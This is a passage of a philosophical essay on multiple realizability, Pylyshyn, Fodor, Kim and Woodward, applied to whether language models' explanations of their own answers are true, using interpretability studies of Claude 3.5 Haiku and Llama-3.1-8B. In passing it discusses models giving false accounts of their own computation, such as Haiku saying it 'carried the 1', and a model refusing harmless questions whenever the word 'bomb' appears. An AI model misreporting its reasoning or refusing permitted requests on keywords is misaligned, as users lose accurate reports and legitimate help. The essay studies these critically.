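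Fodor also allows for exceptions. If one of the states that can realize S₁ happens not to lead to any realizer of S₂, the psychological law fails on that occasion while every physical law holds. He expects psychology to be full of such exceptions and physiology to explain them. This is reasonable, but it makes psychological descriptions harder to refute, since a defender can call any counterexample an exception. For example, someone might say that GPT-4 counts letters, with exceptions. But its accuracy seems to depend on how common the right answer is in ordinary text, and errors that follow a pattern are a reason to look for a different description.

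Fodor's argument already involved computers. He thought it increasingly likely that some automata would fall under psychological kinds without having neurons, in which case no bridge law between psychology and neurology could hold. He complained that the unity of science was never meant to be a doctrine that "Newell, Shaw and Simon" could defeat. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had written some of the first programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles.

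The case for autonomous psychological explanation is compatible with studying a system's internal mechanisms. Fodor says that reduction should aim to explain the physical mechanisms by which events obey the laws of a higher-level science. Researchers who trace a circuit are doing this, and they can succeed without finding a physical kind that matches each psychological kind.

### The next digit after 9 and 1

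The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known example in support of autonomy in 1984, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, runs to a phone booth, and dials a 9 and then a 1. He will almost certainly dial another 1 next. We can predict this because we know that he saw an accident, knows the emergency number, and wants help to come.

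A description of the same episode in terms of neurons and muscles would connect one way of learning the number, and one way of realizing there has been an accident, to one series of finger movements. Another witness might have learned the number from a poster, heard the crash without seeing it, and dialled with the other hand. There is no limit to such variations, and they need not have anything physiological in common, so a science that describes only the physiology will miss what all the witnesses share.

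The encyclopedia's version of the argument goes too far when it adds that the physiological account cannot predict that this witness will dial a 1. If physics is as general as Fodor thinks, a complete enough physical description of the man and the booth would predict the movement of his finger, but it would not generalize to other witnesses. Pylyshyn's example is strong evidence that psychological categories are needed for generality, but weak evidence that lower-level descriptions miss anything about a single case.

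A later essay, Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?*, tests whether a belief really explains a piece of behaviour by asking what would have happened without that belief. His example is an audience that came to his talk because they believed it would take place in that room at that time. They would have stayed away if they had come to believe that he had missed his flight, that the announcement was a practical joke, or that a bomb scare had emptied the building. These ways of changing the belief have no physical form in common, but they would all have had the same effect. Conversely, a poster that recruits volunteers for an experiment works because of what it means, so a differently worded poster with the same meaning would bring in the same people.

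Pylyshyn doesn't think that everything people do has an autonomous psychological explanation. Alcohol slows reactions, for example, and the explanation is biological. Similarly, he says we look for an electrical or mechanical cause when a calculator's printing is faint, but look at its method to explain why it takes longer over a cosine than over a sum. Autonomy therefore has to be established case by case, by showing that a pattern in the behaviour depends on what the system believes or wants, and not on its physical state under some other description.

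### Different realizers in one species, or in one person

Because octopuses are so different from humans, an identity theorist could settle for a theory of human pain. Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that this might not be enough, writing that "Multiple realizability might well begin at home" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The same belief might have radically different neural realizers in two people, in one person at different times, or even in one person at a single moment. Horgan stressed that nobody knew whether this was so. Other philosophers pointed to the brain's plasticity, since different neural structures can come to serve the same function after an injury, during development, or as task demands change.

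These are suggestions about what the evidence might show. The philosopher Carrie Figdor observes that the case for multiple realization in existing creatures still relies mainly on intuition and analogy. A nervous system small enough to try out the alternatives in would help.

In crabs and lobsters, a small group of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives the muscles of the stomach. One of its outputs, the pyloric rhythm, consists of bursts of activity from three types of neuron in a fixed order, repeated about every one and a half seconds in lobsters. A pacemaker group fires first and inhibits the other two types. When the inhibition ends, they fire on the rebound, one sooner than the other.

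Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set the properties of these cells and connections to produce the rhythm. They built a simplified model with one neuron for each of the three types and seven synapses between them. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of the first follower and six of the second. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from 0, which removes the connection, to 100 nanosiemens, enough to dominate the receiving cell while the synapse is active. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

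In 4,047,375 of these networks, or 20%, the cells fired in the right order. For a much stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. They kept only the networks that fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on all 15 features. This left 452,516 networks, or 2.2% of the total.

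The networks that passed had little else in common. All 150 combinations of model neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh, from the first follower to the second, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful networks, and it is also weak in the living animal. In one pair of networks with nearly identical rhythms, every conductance that the researchers plotted differed at least threefold.

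Networks that closely matched the same rhythm could have very different settings. The researchers picked a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm, and found 534, 633 and 207 networks, respectively, that came within 10% of them on all 15 features. In these networks, most synapses still ranged in strength over the full scale. The choice of pacemaker did matter here, because it largely fixes the period.

This is better evidence for the empirical premise than an imagined Martian, though it has limits. The networks are simulations, which the researchers describe as semi-realistic, and they show which settings could produce the rhythm but not how much real lobsters differ. Prinz and colleagues do cite measurements in which the density of a single current in the same identified neuron varied severalfold between animals. A stomach rhythm is also not a psychological state. And a critic can object that all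 these networks share one mechanism with different settings, though this depends on how finely we distinguish mechanisms.

Many mechanisms can produce the rhythm, but not every mechanism can. Nearly 98% of the combinations did not meet the stricter standard, so a network can have almost any value for a given synapse only if its other values compensate.

Networks that behave alike under one set of conditions may also behave differently under others. Certain chemicals change the real circuit's output, and Prinz and colleagues note that requiring their successful networks to respond properly to these chemicals might rule some of them out. A later eLife study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, generated 100 different parameter sets with similar outputs and then disturbed them. The rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than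 changes to the neurons themselves. So a claim that two systems do the same thing needs to specify the range of conditions over which they do it.

### Identities for one species at a time

David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969, in a review of the book that contained Putnam's paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used a lottery as an analogy. "There is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" can all be true, though they look inconsistent, if there is one winner per week and 03 won this week and 61 last week. Claims about pain can be relative in the same way. Pain might be C-fibre firing in humans and something else in molluscs, and each identity could be true within its domain.

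Jaegwon Kim developed this into a theory of local reduction. Under his bridge laws, a creature with structure S is in mental state M if and only if it is in physical state P, and different structures have different laws. Kim accepted that the structures would probably have to be narrower than species, and he argued that reductions in science are generally local.

Temperature was the reductionists' favourite example. In a gas, it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. The identity takes a different form in a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate in place, and another in a plasma. Even a vacuum can have a temperature, although it contains no molecules. Yet textbooks routinely present temperature as a successful reduction. The example is awkward for Putnam in particular, since he had used "temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy" as his model of a successful identity.

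The example of temperature, which is realized differently in a gas, a solid and a vacuum, does less damage to the argument from multiple realizability than it seems to. Physicists have a single definition that covers all these cases, which relates a system's temperature to how its entropy changes as it gains energy. This explains why all three can be at the same temperature. Nobody has a comparable account of what a human brain and an octopus brain have in common when both are in pain, unless it is a functional one of the kind Putnam proposed. Local reduction identifies pain with a different physical state in each kind of structure, but doesn't explain why all of those states are pain.

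Horgan's suggestion also makes trouble for local reduction. If realizers vary within a species, the domain of each reduction has to shrink, and if they vary within one person from day to day, each law would cover only one brain on one day. Ned Block had already argued that psychology would lose nearly all its generalizations if it divided its kinds this finely. The lobster simulations suggest how this could happen, since no single list of conductances fits even one species' rhythm. There may still be a local reduction at a coarser level, in terms of a pacemaker and cells that rebound from inhibition at different speeds, but it is unclear whether that would support Kim's position.

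Kim also used multiple realizability against the people who relied on it. He argued that no new causal powers magically emerge at higher levels, so a pain can do only what its physical realizer can do. If the realizers are all different, pains have no powers in common for a science to study. He concluded that such kinds are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds", a conclusion that Ron McClamrock quotes and rejects in *Emergence Unscathed* (1993). Fodor had already provided the basis for an answer. Physically different states can share some of their effects, and the lower-level science can often explain why. For example, thousands of differently tuned lobster networks all fire in the same order without any new powers magically emerging.

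Robert Richardson gave a more technical reply in 1979, arguing that the standard account of reduction never needed bridge laws that run both ways. A psychological fact can be derived from a physical one if the physical state suffices for the psychological state, even if other physical states would also suffice. This does not refute Putnam's argument against identity, but it weakens the inference from "not identical" to "not reducible".

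The most persuasive response accepts that a psychological state can be physically realized in many ways, but asks why this should favour one level of explanation over another. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) takes reductionism to include two claims: that physics can explain every occurrence that a higher science can explain, and that physics can explain every higher-level law. Neither claim requires a one-to-one match between higher-level and physical kinds. Sober grants that a higher-level explanation has breadth, because it covers many cases whose details differ, but a lower-level explanation has depth, because it gives more detail about the case at hand. Scientists want both, and which they should prefer depends on what they are trying to find out. An epidemiologist studying emergency calls needs the generalization about witnesses, while a neurologist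 whose patient keeps dialling 9-1 and stopping needs to know what is happening in the patient's nerves.

A moderate autonomy therefore seems right, on which psychological explanations can be good without being translated into lower-level terms. This does not imply that psychologists should ignore neuroscience, which is how Polger describes the strongest version of the view. Polger doubts the evidence even for the moderate version. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, he and Lawrence Shapiro argue that naturally occurring multiple realization is fairly uncommon, so it cannot justify the autonomy of the special sciences. Even if it were common in some fields, such as economics, they argue, that would not justify the autonomy of psychology. Polger nevertheless says that the antireductionist position is still the mainstream one.

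### Checking a report without a one-to-one match

A model's statement "I added the two numbers" may be true even if researchers find no component in it that matches one they found in another model. Haiku combines a rough size with a last digit, Llama-3.1-8B places numbers on circles, and a cash register works column by column, but all three can add. A checker who treated one model's circuit as the template for addition would be like a biologist who defined the rhythm by the conductances of a single lobster and so had to reject several hundred thousand networks that also produce it.

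The report needs a realizer in this system, on this occasion. Richardson's point about one-way laws means the checker only has to show that these states, related in this way, are enough to make the statement true, not what addition or carrying would look like in every possible machine. Haiku's "carried the 1" fails because nothing in the published circuit functions as a carry, and multiple realizability doesn't support a description that has no known realizer.

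The autonomy of psychological explanation gives even less support to any particular description. A description in terms of belief and intention can be a good kind of explanation and still be wrong about the case at hand. If a man has dialled 9 and 1, "He is calling for help" is a respectable psychological explanation of his behaviour. But he may be calling a friend in New York whose number begins with 917, in which case the explanation is false and his next digit will be a 7. Fitting a description to a system afterwards is also too easy to be strong evidence that the description is correct. Putnam remarked that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description, which is why his hypothesis about pain also had to specify the kind of organization.

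A model that says it refused a request because the request was dangerous is also giving the kind of explanation Pylyshyn defends, and the lack of a "danger neuron" is not enough to reject it. But the explanation must still pass his test. If it is right, the model should still refuse when someone rewords the request but keeps the danger, and should comply when someone removes the danger but keeps most of the words. If the model instead refuses whenever the word "bomb" appears, even in questions about bath bombs and box-office bombs, the explanation is wrong, even if psychological explanation is autonomous.

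## When a difference in mechanism counts against a description

Systems with different mechanisms can fit the same description, but some differences make the description false. Two lobsters can have very different synapses and both produce the pyloric rhythm. Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike a pupil, adds without carrying, so "carried the 1" is false of it. Any two systems differ in some way, so anyone checking a report needs to know which differences affect whether it is true. Most of the philosophers who have worked hardest on this question were critics of Putnam and Fodor. These critics suspected that the usual examples of multiple realization depended on counting some differences and ignoring others.

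### Coarse minds and fine brains

The grain of a description is how finely it distinguishes one state or process from another. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) argued that philosophers had used a coarse grain for minds and a fine one for brains. Putnam counted hunger in a human and hunger in an octopus as the same state, although the two animals seek different foods, in different ways and under different conditions. Yet he treated the differences between their brains as decisive. Mismatched grains make it easy to find one mental state with many physical realizers.

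Bechtel and Mundale think that mental states and brain states match up again once we classify both at the same grain. At a coarse grain, humans and octopuses both get hungry, and both have activity in brain areas that serve feeding. At a fine grain, their hunger differs, and so do the brain states behind it. In the journal version, *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), they add that philosophers also failed to ask what a given classification of mental or brain states was for.

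Bechtel and Mundale's evidence is that neuroscientists routinely identify the same brain areas in different animals. Korbinian Brodmann, whose map of 47 areas in the human brain is still in use, studied 55 species and gave the same number to areas that he thought corresponded. Researchers learned much of what they know about human vision from studying macaques. Brain-imaging studies average activity over many people, and Bechtel and Mundale point out that the averages would show no pattern if people's brains had little in common.

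This evidence is weaker against Putnam than it looks, because Brodmann's species were all mammals, while Putnam's argument also covers the octopus. Figdor also notes that imaging studies often find different brain areas active when different people do the same task, or when one person repeats it. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, meaning that structurally different elements can do the same job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth Aizawa argues that multiple realization would not prevent comparisons of brains across species.

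The advice to keep the grain constant is also hard to follow, because the grain of "hunger" and the grain of "activity in this area" have no common unit. If we can tell that two grains are equal only because the mental and neural categories line up, the rule guarantees the result it was supposed to test. Bechtel and Mundale's point about purpose is more useful. Someone predicting whether a human and an octopus will look for food can treat them as being in the same state, but someone who has to feed them must treat their states as different.

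The same mismatch can occur when someone compares a model's report with a circuit. "I added 36 and 59" is a coarse description, and an attribution graph is a very fine one. Criticizing the report for leaving out the features for particular pairs of digits is like criticizing the word "hungry" for leaving out the neurons. The complaint about the carry is different because the report specifically mentioned a carry.

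### Corkscrews and eyes

In *Multiple Realizations* (2000), Lawrence Shapiro argues that two things count as different realizations only if they differ in properties that affect how they contribute to the capacity in question. Steel and aluminium corkscrews don't meet this test, because both metals are rigid enough and the difference between them has no effect on how the device removes a cork. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew do, because the first pulls with a single hinged lever and the second with two levers.

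He then posed a dilemma. If two realizers share most of their causally relevant properties, they aren't really distinct. If they share few or none, hardly any laws will be true of both, and a science gains little by grouping them together. The few laws that remain will be "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can be used to catch mice.

The dilemma is weaker than it seems because many cases fall between "most" and "few". Waiter's and winged corkscrews pull differently, but both need a cork firm enough to hold a screw. A science of corkscrews could include quite a few generalizations that apply to both.

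Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, objected that Shapiro had overlooked natural selection, the main source of multiple realization. Selection favours variants for their effects, so it cannot distinguish between structures that have the same effects. Biologists once thought that all genes were made of DNA. They later found viruses whose genes are made of RNA, and then prions, which are proteins that pass on their shape without nucleic acid. Rosenberg expects the realizers of most functions to diverge in this way eventually. Ordinary training of a neural network similarly favours certain outputs regardless of the method that produces them.

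Rosenberg concedes that selection can produce only similar functions, not identical ones. Mark Couch based an objection on this point in 2004. Anyone who claims a case of multiple realization has to show that the physical states differ in type and that the functions are the same in type, and a critic can attack either claim. Putnam had been struck by how similar octopus and mammal eyes are. Couch pointed out that octopus and primate eyes have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, and therefore respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. When we look closely enough to see that the mechanisms differ, we can often see that the functions differ too.

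Taken strictly, Couch's standard would mean that two people with different reaction times do not share the capacity to see. A usable criterion has to allow some variation within a kind. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, published in 2016, give four conditions for two things to be multiple realizers of a kind:

1. One way of classifying things puts both in the same kind.
2. Another way of classifying things puts them in different kinds.
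3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that qualify them for the shared kind in the first.
4. The difference between them is more than the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

In their summary, the two must be "differently the same". Corkscrews with handles of different colours fail the third condition, because colour doesn't affect how a corkscrew pulls corks. Handle length affects the pull, but a slightly longer handle is only an individual difference, so it fails the fourth. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one meet all four conditions.

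Polger and Shapiro conclude that real cases of multiple realization are much rarer than philosophers had assumed. They discuss an apparent case of one function with two realizers, in which researchers rerouted the visual nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but less well than normal ferrets, and their sight was good to the extent that the rewired tissue had reorganized itself to resemble visual cortex. Others accept the criterion but reject this conclusion. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology*, for example, argues that biological cases meeting the four conditions are not hard to find.

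Levin (2016), in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, finds the criterion plausible but worries it may be hard to apply. Polger and Shapiro say it begs the question to assume that a machine with a psychology like ours would have processing units relevantly different from those in our brains. Levin replies that if silicon circuits can count as relevantly similar to neurons, the standard of similarity is very liberal. It might then be more natural to say that the machine and the brain realize the same state differently.

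Carl Gillett objected that Shapiro's argument assumes a "flat" view of realization, on which a realized property and its realizer belong to the same object. On Gillett's "dimensioned" view, they can belong to a whole and its parts. For example, a diamond is hard enough to scratch glass, but its carbon atoms are not hard and cannot scratch anything. Each atom holds its neighbours in position, and together they make the diamond hard. On this view, parts with quite different causal powers can make up wholes with the same power, so neither horn of Shapiro's dilemma is convincing. Steel and aluminium might then be two ways of realizing the rigidity that a corkscrew needs.

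Aizawa added that differences among the parts can compensate for one another and leave the higher-level property exactly the same. The simulated lobster networks come close to this, since a strong synapse in one place can make up for a weak one elsewhere. Levin thinks Gillett and Aizawa make multiple realization too easy, and that seems right for corkscrews.

Someone checking a self-explanation is judging one sentence about one system, so they don't have to settle how common multiple realization is. They can take from Shapiro the idea that a difference matters only relative to a capacity, though here the sentence, rather than a science, determines which capacity. They still need a rule for deciding when a difference is relevant.

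### A pigeon that pecks at red

In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at red things and nothing else, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Scarlet", a shade of red, is too specific to explain the peck, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. "Coloured" is too general, because the pigeon would have ignored a blue one. Yablo called a cause proportional to its effect when it includes what the effect needed and no more.

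Woodward (2018) develops the idea in *Explanatory Autonomy* using an interventionist theory of causation, in which one variable causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. The variable "scarlet or not scarlet" is a poor choice for explaining the pigeon's pecking because "not scarlet" covers both crimson, which it pecks at, and blue, which it doesn't. A variable with a value for every shade would predict the pecking perfectly but would include many distinctions that don't affect it. "Red or not red" includes only the distinction that does. The comparison has to cover all the relevant colours, because if the only alternatives were scarlet and blue, "scarlet" would work as well as "red".

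Woodward also introduces conditional irrelevance, which says when lower-level detail has nothing to add. Changing the exact shade can change what the pigeon does, for instance if the change is from scarlet to blue. But once we hold fixed that the triangle is red, no further change of shade matters. More generally, let l and l′ be any two lower-level states, let h(l) be the higher-level value that goes with l, and let Y(l) be the outcome. The lower-level detail is conditionally irrelevant to the outcome if

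Y(l) = Y(l′) whenever h(l) = h(l′).

*Autonomy generalised* emphasizes, in an account based on Woodward's, that some details of a mechanism can be irrelevant while others matter. A detail can also be irrelevant to one outcome but relevant to another. If a pigeon trained to peck at red pecked faster at scarlet than at crimson, the shade would affect how fast it pecked but not whether it pecked.

Interventionists often measure an explanation by the questions it can answer about what would have happened if things had been different. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) adopts the view that one generalization explains more than another if it answers a wider range of these questions. The paper acknowledges other accounts of explanatory power, but this one suits self-explanations well because an experimenter can check the answers they imply.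 For example, "I pecked because it was red" implies that a crimson triangle would have got the same response and that a blue one would not.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Earlier work had found that the model represents the months as points on a circle, so an obvious guess had been that it starts at August and moves halfway round. The model uses the same addition mechanism for days of the week, hours of the day and ordinary sums.

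The model does most of the addition in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. It represents the total on the circles it uses for numbers in general, whose periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than a 12-month year. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the interpretability company behind much of the work, explains the method using 6+8. On the circle of period 2, the model adds 0 and 0 to get 0. On the circle of period 5, it adds 1 and 3 to get 4. On the circle of period 10, it adds 6 and 8, which wraps around to 4. These results fit both 4 and 14, and a larger circle distinguishes between them.

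Feucht and colleagues traced the computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Each belongs to a group that handles one period. Switching off all 28 reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the total is odd or even. Without these two, the model put more probability on neighbouring months.

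The best evidence that the model adds comes from moving internal states between questions. When the researchers put the relevant part of the state for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, whatever the question. It gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. In the reverse test, they put the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. States from questions with totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers when moved into sums, even though the answer to both questions is March. So at this stage the model has a total and has not yet reduced it to a month number from 1 to 12.

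Goodfire calls this account "compelling, but incomplete". The researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size to change the answer by adjusting them directly. They did not study how the model turns 14 into February, and they studied only one model and only questions that ask for a later date.

### Three imagined reports

Suppose Llama answered "February" and then explained itself in one of three ways. These explanations are hypothetical, since Feucht and colleagues did not ask the model how it got its answers.

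The report "I worked out the date" is true. It implies that a different starting month or interval would have led to a different answer. The researchers confirmed this by replacing each separately. For example, when they replaced April with October in a question about two months after April, the model answered December. In the layer where the adding happens, such replacements had the expected effect more than 95% of the time. Adding, counting and moving round a circle would all pass this test, so the difference between them doesn't count against the report. For the same reason, we can't tell from the report which one the model used.

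"I added and wrapped around" is more informative and harder to judge. "I added" is right, since it implies that a total of 15 would have led to March, and the transplanted sums confirm this. "Wrapped around" could just mean that the total went past December and the answer came from the start of the next year, which is also true. But it could mean that the model subtracted 12, and nobody knows whether it did. Llama is poor at questions that explicitly ask for the remainder after dividing a sum by 12, and does better when the same arithmetic is about months. This suggests that it has no general procedure for remainders and may have learned which month goes with which total.

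The phrase could also mean that the model moved round its circle of months, but this is probably false. The circle is present at the word "August", but at the last token the researchers could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, after the adding was done. The model's errors are also evidence against this reading. On a circle, four months after November is no harder than four months after January, because December and January are neighbours like any others. But Llama got every question right when the total was 12 or less, and only 55% right when it was more.

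"I counted through the months" is a false description of how Llama gets its answer. Someone who counts six months from August goes through September, October and so on, without ever computing 14. If Llama did this, inserting the internal state from "6+8=" should not make it answer February, but it usually does. Counting also gets harder with more steps, yet Llama correctly answers eleven months after January, which takes eleven steps. Two months after December takes only two steps, but its total is 14, which puts it in the group of problems where Llama makes its mistakes. Llama might count but tend to make errors when it crosses the new year. That would explain the mistakes, but not why inserting the state from "6+8=" usually produces February.

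The model would give the same correct answer with any of the three reports. Whether the difference between adding and counting matters depends on which report it gives. If the model added, "I worked out the date" is still true, but "I counted through the months" is false.

### When the algorithm shows in the errors

The model's errors show that the difference between adding and moving round a circle is more than a technicality, even though both methods give February. In the original study, Llama correctly answered 100% of questions with totals up to 12, 68% with totals from 13 to 24, and 31% with totals from 25 to 36. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, extended the questions to totals of 96. Accuracy kept falling as the totals grew, and was 36.3% over all 1,074 questions.

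Conditional irrelevance fails here. Totals of 2, 14, 26 and 38 all give the answer February. If the model used only the place in the year, totals that share a place would give the same answer with the same chance of being right, whatever their size. In Llama, the size of the total makes a large difference. The report "I only kept track of where I was in the year" would therefore mislead someone who relies on the answer, because it implies that 14 months after August is no harder to work out than 2 months after.

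Knowing the algorithm also helps locate errors. Llama tends to get "twenty months after October" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues moved the internal states from wrongly answered questions into ordinary sums, the model produced the correct total (30 for this question) 63% of the time. In many of these cases, the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. The report "I added, then turned the total into a month" would therefore be useful even when the answer was wrong, because the user would know to check the second step.

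Errors are only indirect evidence about an algorithm, though, because a model can run the same algorithm well or badly. Todd and colleagues gave Llama extra training on questions with totals up to 24, and its accuracy over the full range rose to 71.9%. The circles with decimal periods became sharper, while those with other periods hardly changed. So the retrained model probably still adds, and "I added" would be as true of it as before, even though it makes far fewer mistakes.

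They also trained another copy only to bring its internal circles closer to the ideal shape, without ever rewarding a correct month, and its accuracy reached 73.3%. But when the researchers copied just the sharpened circles into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the retrained and original states differed most recovered most of the gain, so training had evidently changed something else as well, perhaps how the model converts totals to months. If the retrained model reported "I got better because my numbers became clearer", that would fit the pictures of the circles but explain at best a small part of the improvement.

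### A test for differences

A difference between the mechanism a system reports and the one it uses counts against the report if it makes the report imply a wrong answer to a what-if question. To test this, a checker writes down what the report implies would have happened if the input or some internal step had been different. The checker then finds out what the system does in those cases, by asking it other questions or by intervening on its internal states, and compares the results with those predictions.

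Haiku's report that it "carried the 1" fails this test because its estimate of the total survived when researchers suppressed the last-digit path. But running Haiku on a different make of chip would not change any answer the report implies, so the chip, like the corkscrew's metal, doesn't count against the report.

The test depends on what a report implies, which depends partly on who is asking and why. Someone booking an appointment who hears "I counted six months on from August" may want to know only that the answer is six months after August, not five. An engineer asking the same question to predict failures would take "counted" literally. When the purpose is unclear, it is fairest to judge the report under each reasonable reading, as with "wrapped around", and to say which reading it fails.

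Vague reports such as "I worked it out" pass easily because they imply little. A checker should therefore record both how many what-if questions a report answers and whether the answers are right.

The range of questions matters too. For totals up to 12, adding, counting and moving round a circle all predict the right month, and Llama always gives it. Someone who asked only about dates within one calendar year, and never examined the model's internals, would have no reason to prefer any of the three accounts.

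## What must be inside a system for its stated reasons to be true

When a report names a procedure, such as counting through the months, a checker knows what to look for, but many self-explanations give only a reason. Suppose a user asks a model which of two vases is older and mentions that a museum curator picked the blue one. The model also picks the blue one and, when asked why, replies "I chose it because I believed the expert". A checker can't tell from that reply how the model compared the vases, or whether it did.

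The reply is an example of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and reasons. The same choice could have other explanations. The model might have recognised the vases from its training text, or it might favour whichever option the user mentioned last. It might also agree with anyone the user quotes, whether or not that person is a curator. Philosophers disagree about what has to happen inside a system for its stated reason to be the true one, and so about what evidence would show that it isn't.

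### Reasons as causes

In the 1950s many philosophers, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle, held that reasons don't cause actions. They thought a reason shows why an action was sensible, whereas causation involves laws of nature. They also thought people know why they acted without knowing any such laws. Donald Davidson argued against them in his 1963 essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, the first in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001).

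For Davidson, a reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that the action is of that kind. A man flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes that the switch will do it. But someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, "yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". The model might register the curator's opinion, treat curators as reliable, and still pick the blue vase only because the user mentioned it last. Its belief would justify the choice without helping to produce it. Davidson saw no better way to explain what makes a reason the one someone acted on than to say that it causes the action.

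Davidson answered the point about laws with an example. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody expects a law that connects page 5 stories with page 13 stories. The relevant laws describe the same events in other terms. In the same way, a reason can cause an action even if the laws that cover both are about neurons. Marras (1999) notes that the 1963 essay didn't explain how reasons can be causes, and that Davidson first did so in *Mental Events* (1970). There he argued that mental events are physical events, though no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. So Davidson's account requires an internal cause, but not a separate component for each belief.

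The main difficulty is that a reason can cause an action in the wrong way, as Davidson himself showed in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His belief and desire caused the slip, but he did not let go for that reason. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way. A language model could have a similar problem. The curator's remark puts the word "blue" into the prompt once more, and the repetition alone might make "blue" a more likely answer. The remark would then have caused the choice without the model believing the curator.

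Critics also objected that if all the strict laws are physical, the fact that a state is a belief about a curator makes no difference to what it causes. An interventionist like Woodward can partly answer this. If changing what the state represents about the curator changes the choice, its content makes a difference, whatever form the laws take.

In a later essay on weakness of will, Davidson added that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent thinks best. Someone who explains an action by citing the reason they think best can therefore be wrong about why they acted. This is a particular risk with language models, which are good at finding reasons that sound convincing.

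### Beliefs that act one at a time

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that ordinary talk of belief requires more than an internal cause. Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes to something that can be true or false. In their view, folk psychology assumes that these attitudes have meanings, help to cause behaviour, and are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues call these three assumptions propositional modularity.

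If beliefs and desires are discrete, we can ask which of two reasons led to an action or a conclusion. Suppose Alice wants to go to her office to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would be enough to bring her in. According to folk psychology, she may have gone in only to talk to her assistant, even though she would otherwise have gone in for the e-mail. Similarly, suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel where the butler claims to have spent the evening is closed, and that the train the butler claims to have taken no longer runs. Clouseau may infer that the butler is lying from either belief alone, or from both.

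Testing a reason by removing it can mislead in Alice's case. Without the wish to see her assistant, she would still go to the office, because her other wish would be enough to make her go. A checker might wrongly conclude that the wish to see her assistant had nothing to do with her going.

To show how a system could store information without discrete beliefs, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", were true or false. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and it received each sentence as a string of ones and zeros. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained a second network on the same sentences and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs".

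Each connection in the first network helps store many sentences, and each answer depends on many connections. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs' fur was active while it judged a sentence about cats. They also found no part of the second network that held the extra sentence. This comparison proves less than it seems to, because two networks with different starting weights would also differ throughout even if they were trained on identical sentences.

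Ramsey and colleagues added that the many networks that could store "Dogs have fur" share no feature that would make them a kind in a science of networks. Fodor had used a similar point about physics to defend psychology's autonomy. Ramsey and colleagues used it to argue against belief, because they took their network as a model of psychology itself rather than of the hardware underneath.

They argue that if human memory works like this network, then eliminativism about propositional attitudes is right and there are no beliefs. They don't argue that human memory does work this way. They also admit that it is a judgment call whether a new theory eliminates the things an old theory described or only corrects the description. Astronomers who abandoned Ptolemy's system still accepted that the planets existed, but chemists who abandoned phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from things as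 they burn, concluded that it had never existed.

Andy Clark and others replied that Ramsey and colleagues should have looked for beliefs in a trained network's activations rather than in its fixed weights. The activations change with each input and may form groups that an observer can interpret. Ramsey and colleagues objected that a momentary pattern can't be a belief, since people keep their beliefs while they aren't using them. That objection is fair for stored memories, but a self-explanation usually concerns one occasion. "I believed the expert" may therefore be true as long as a state with the right content was active at the time and affected the choice.

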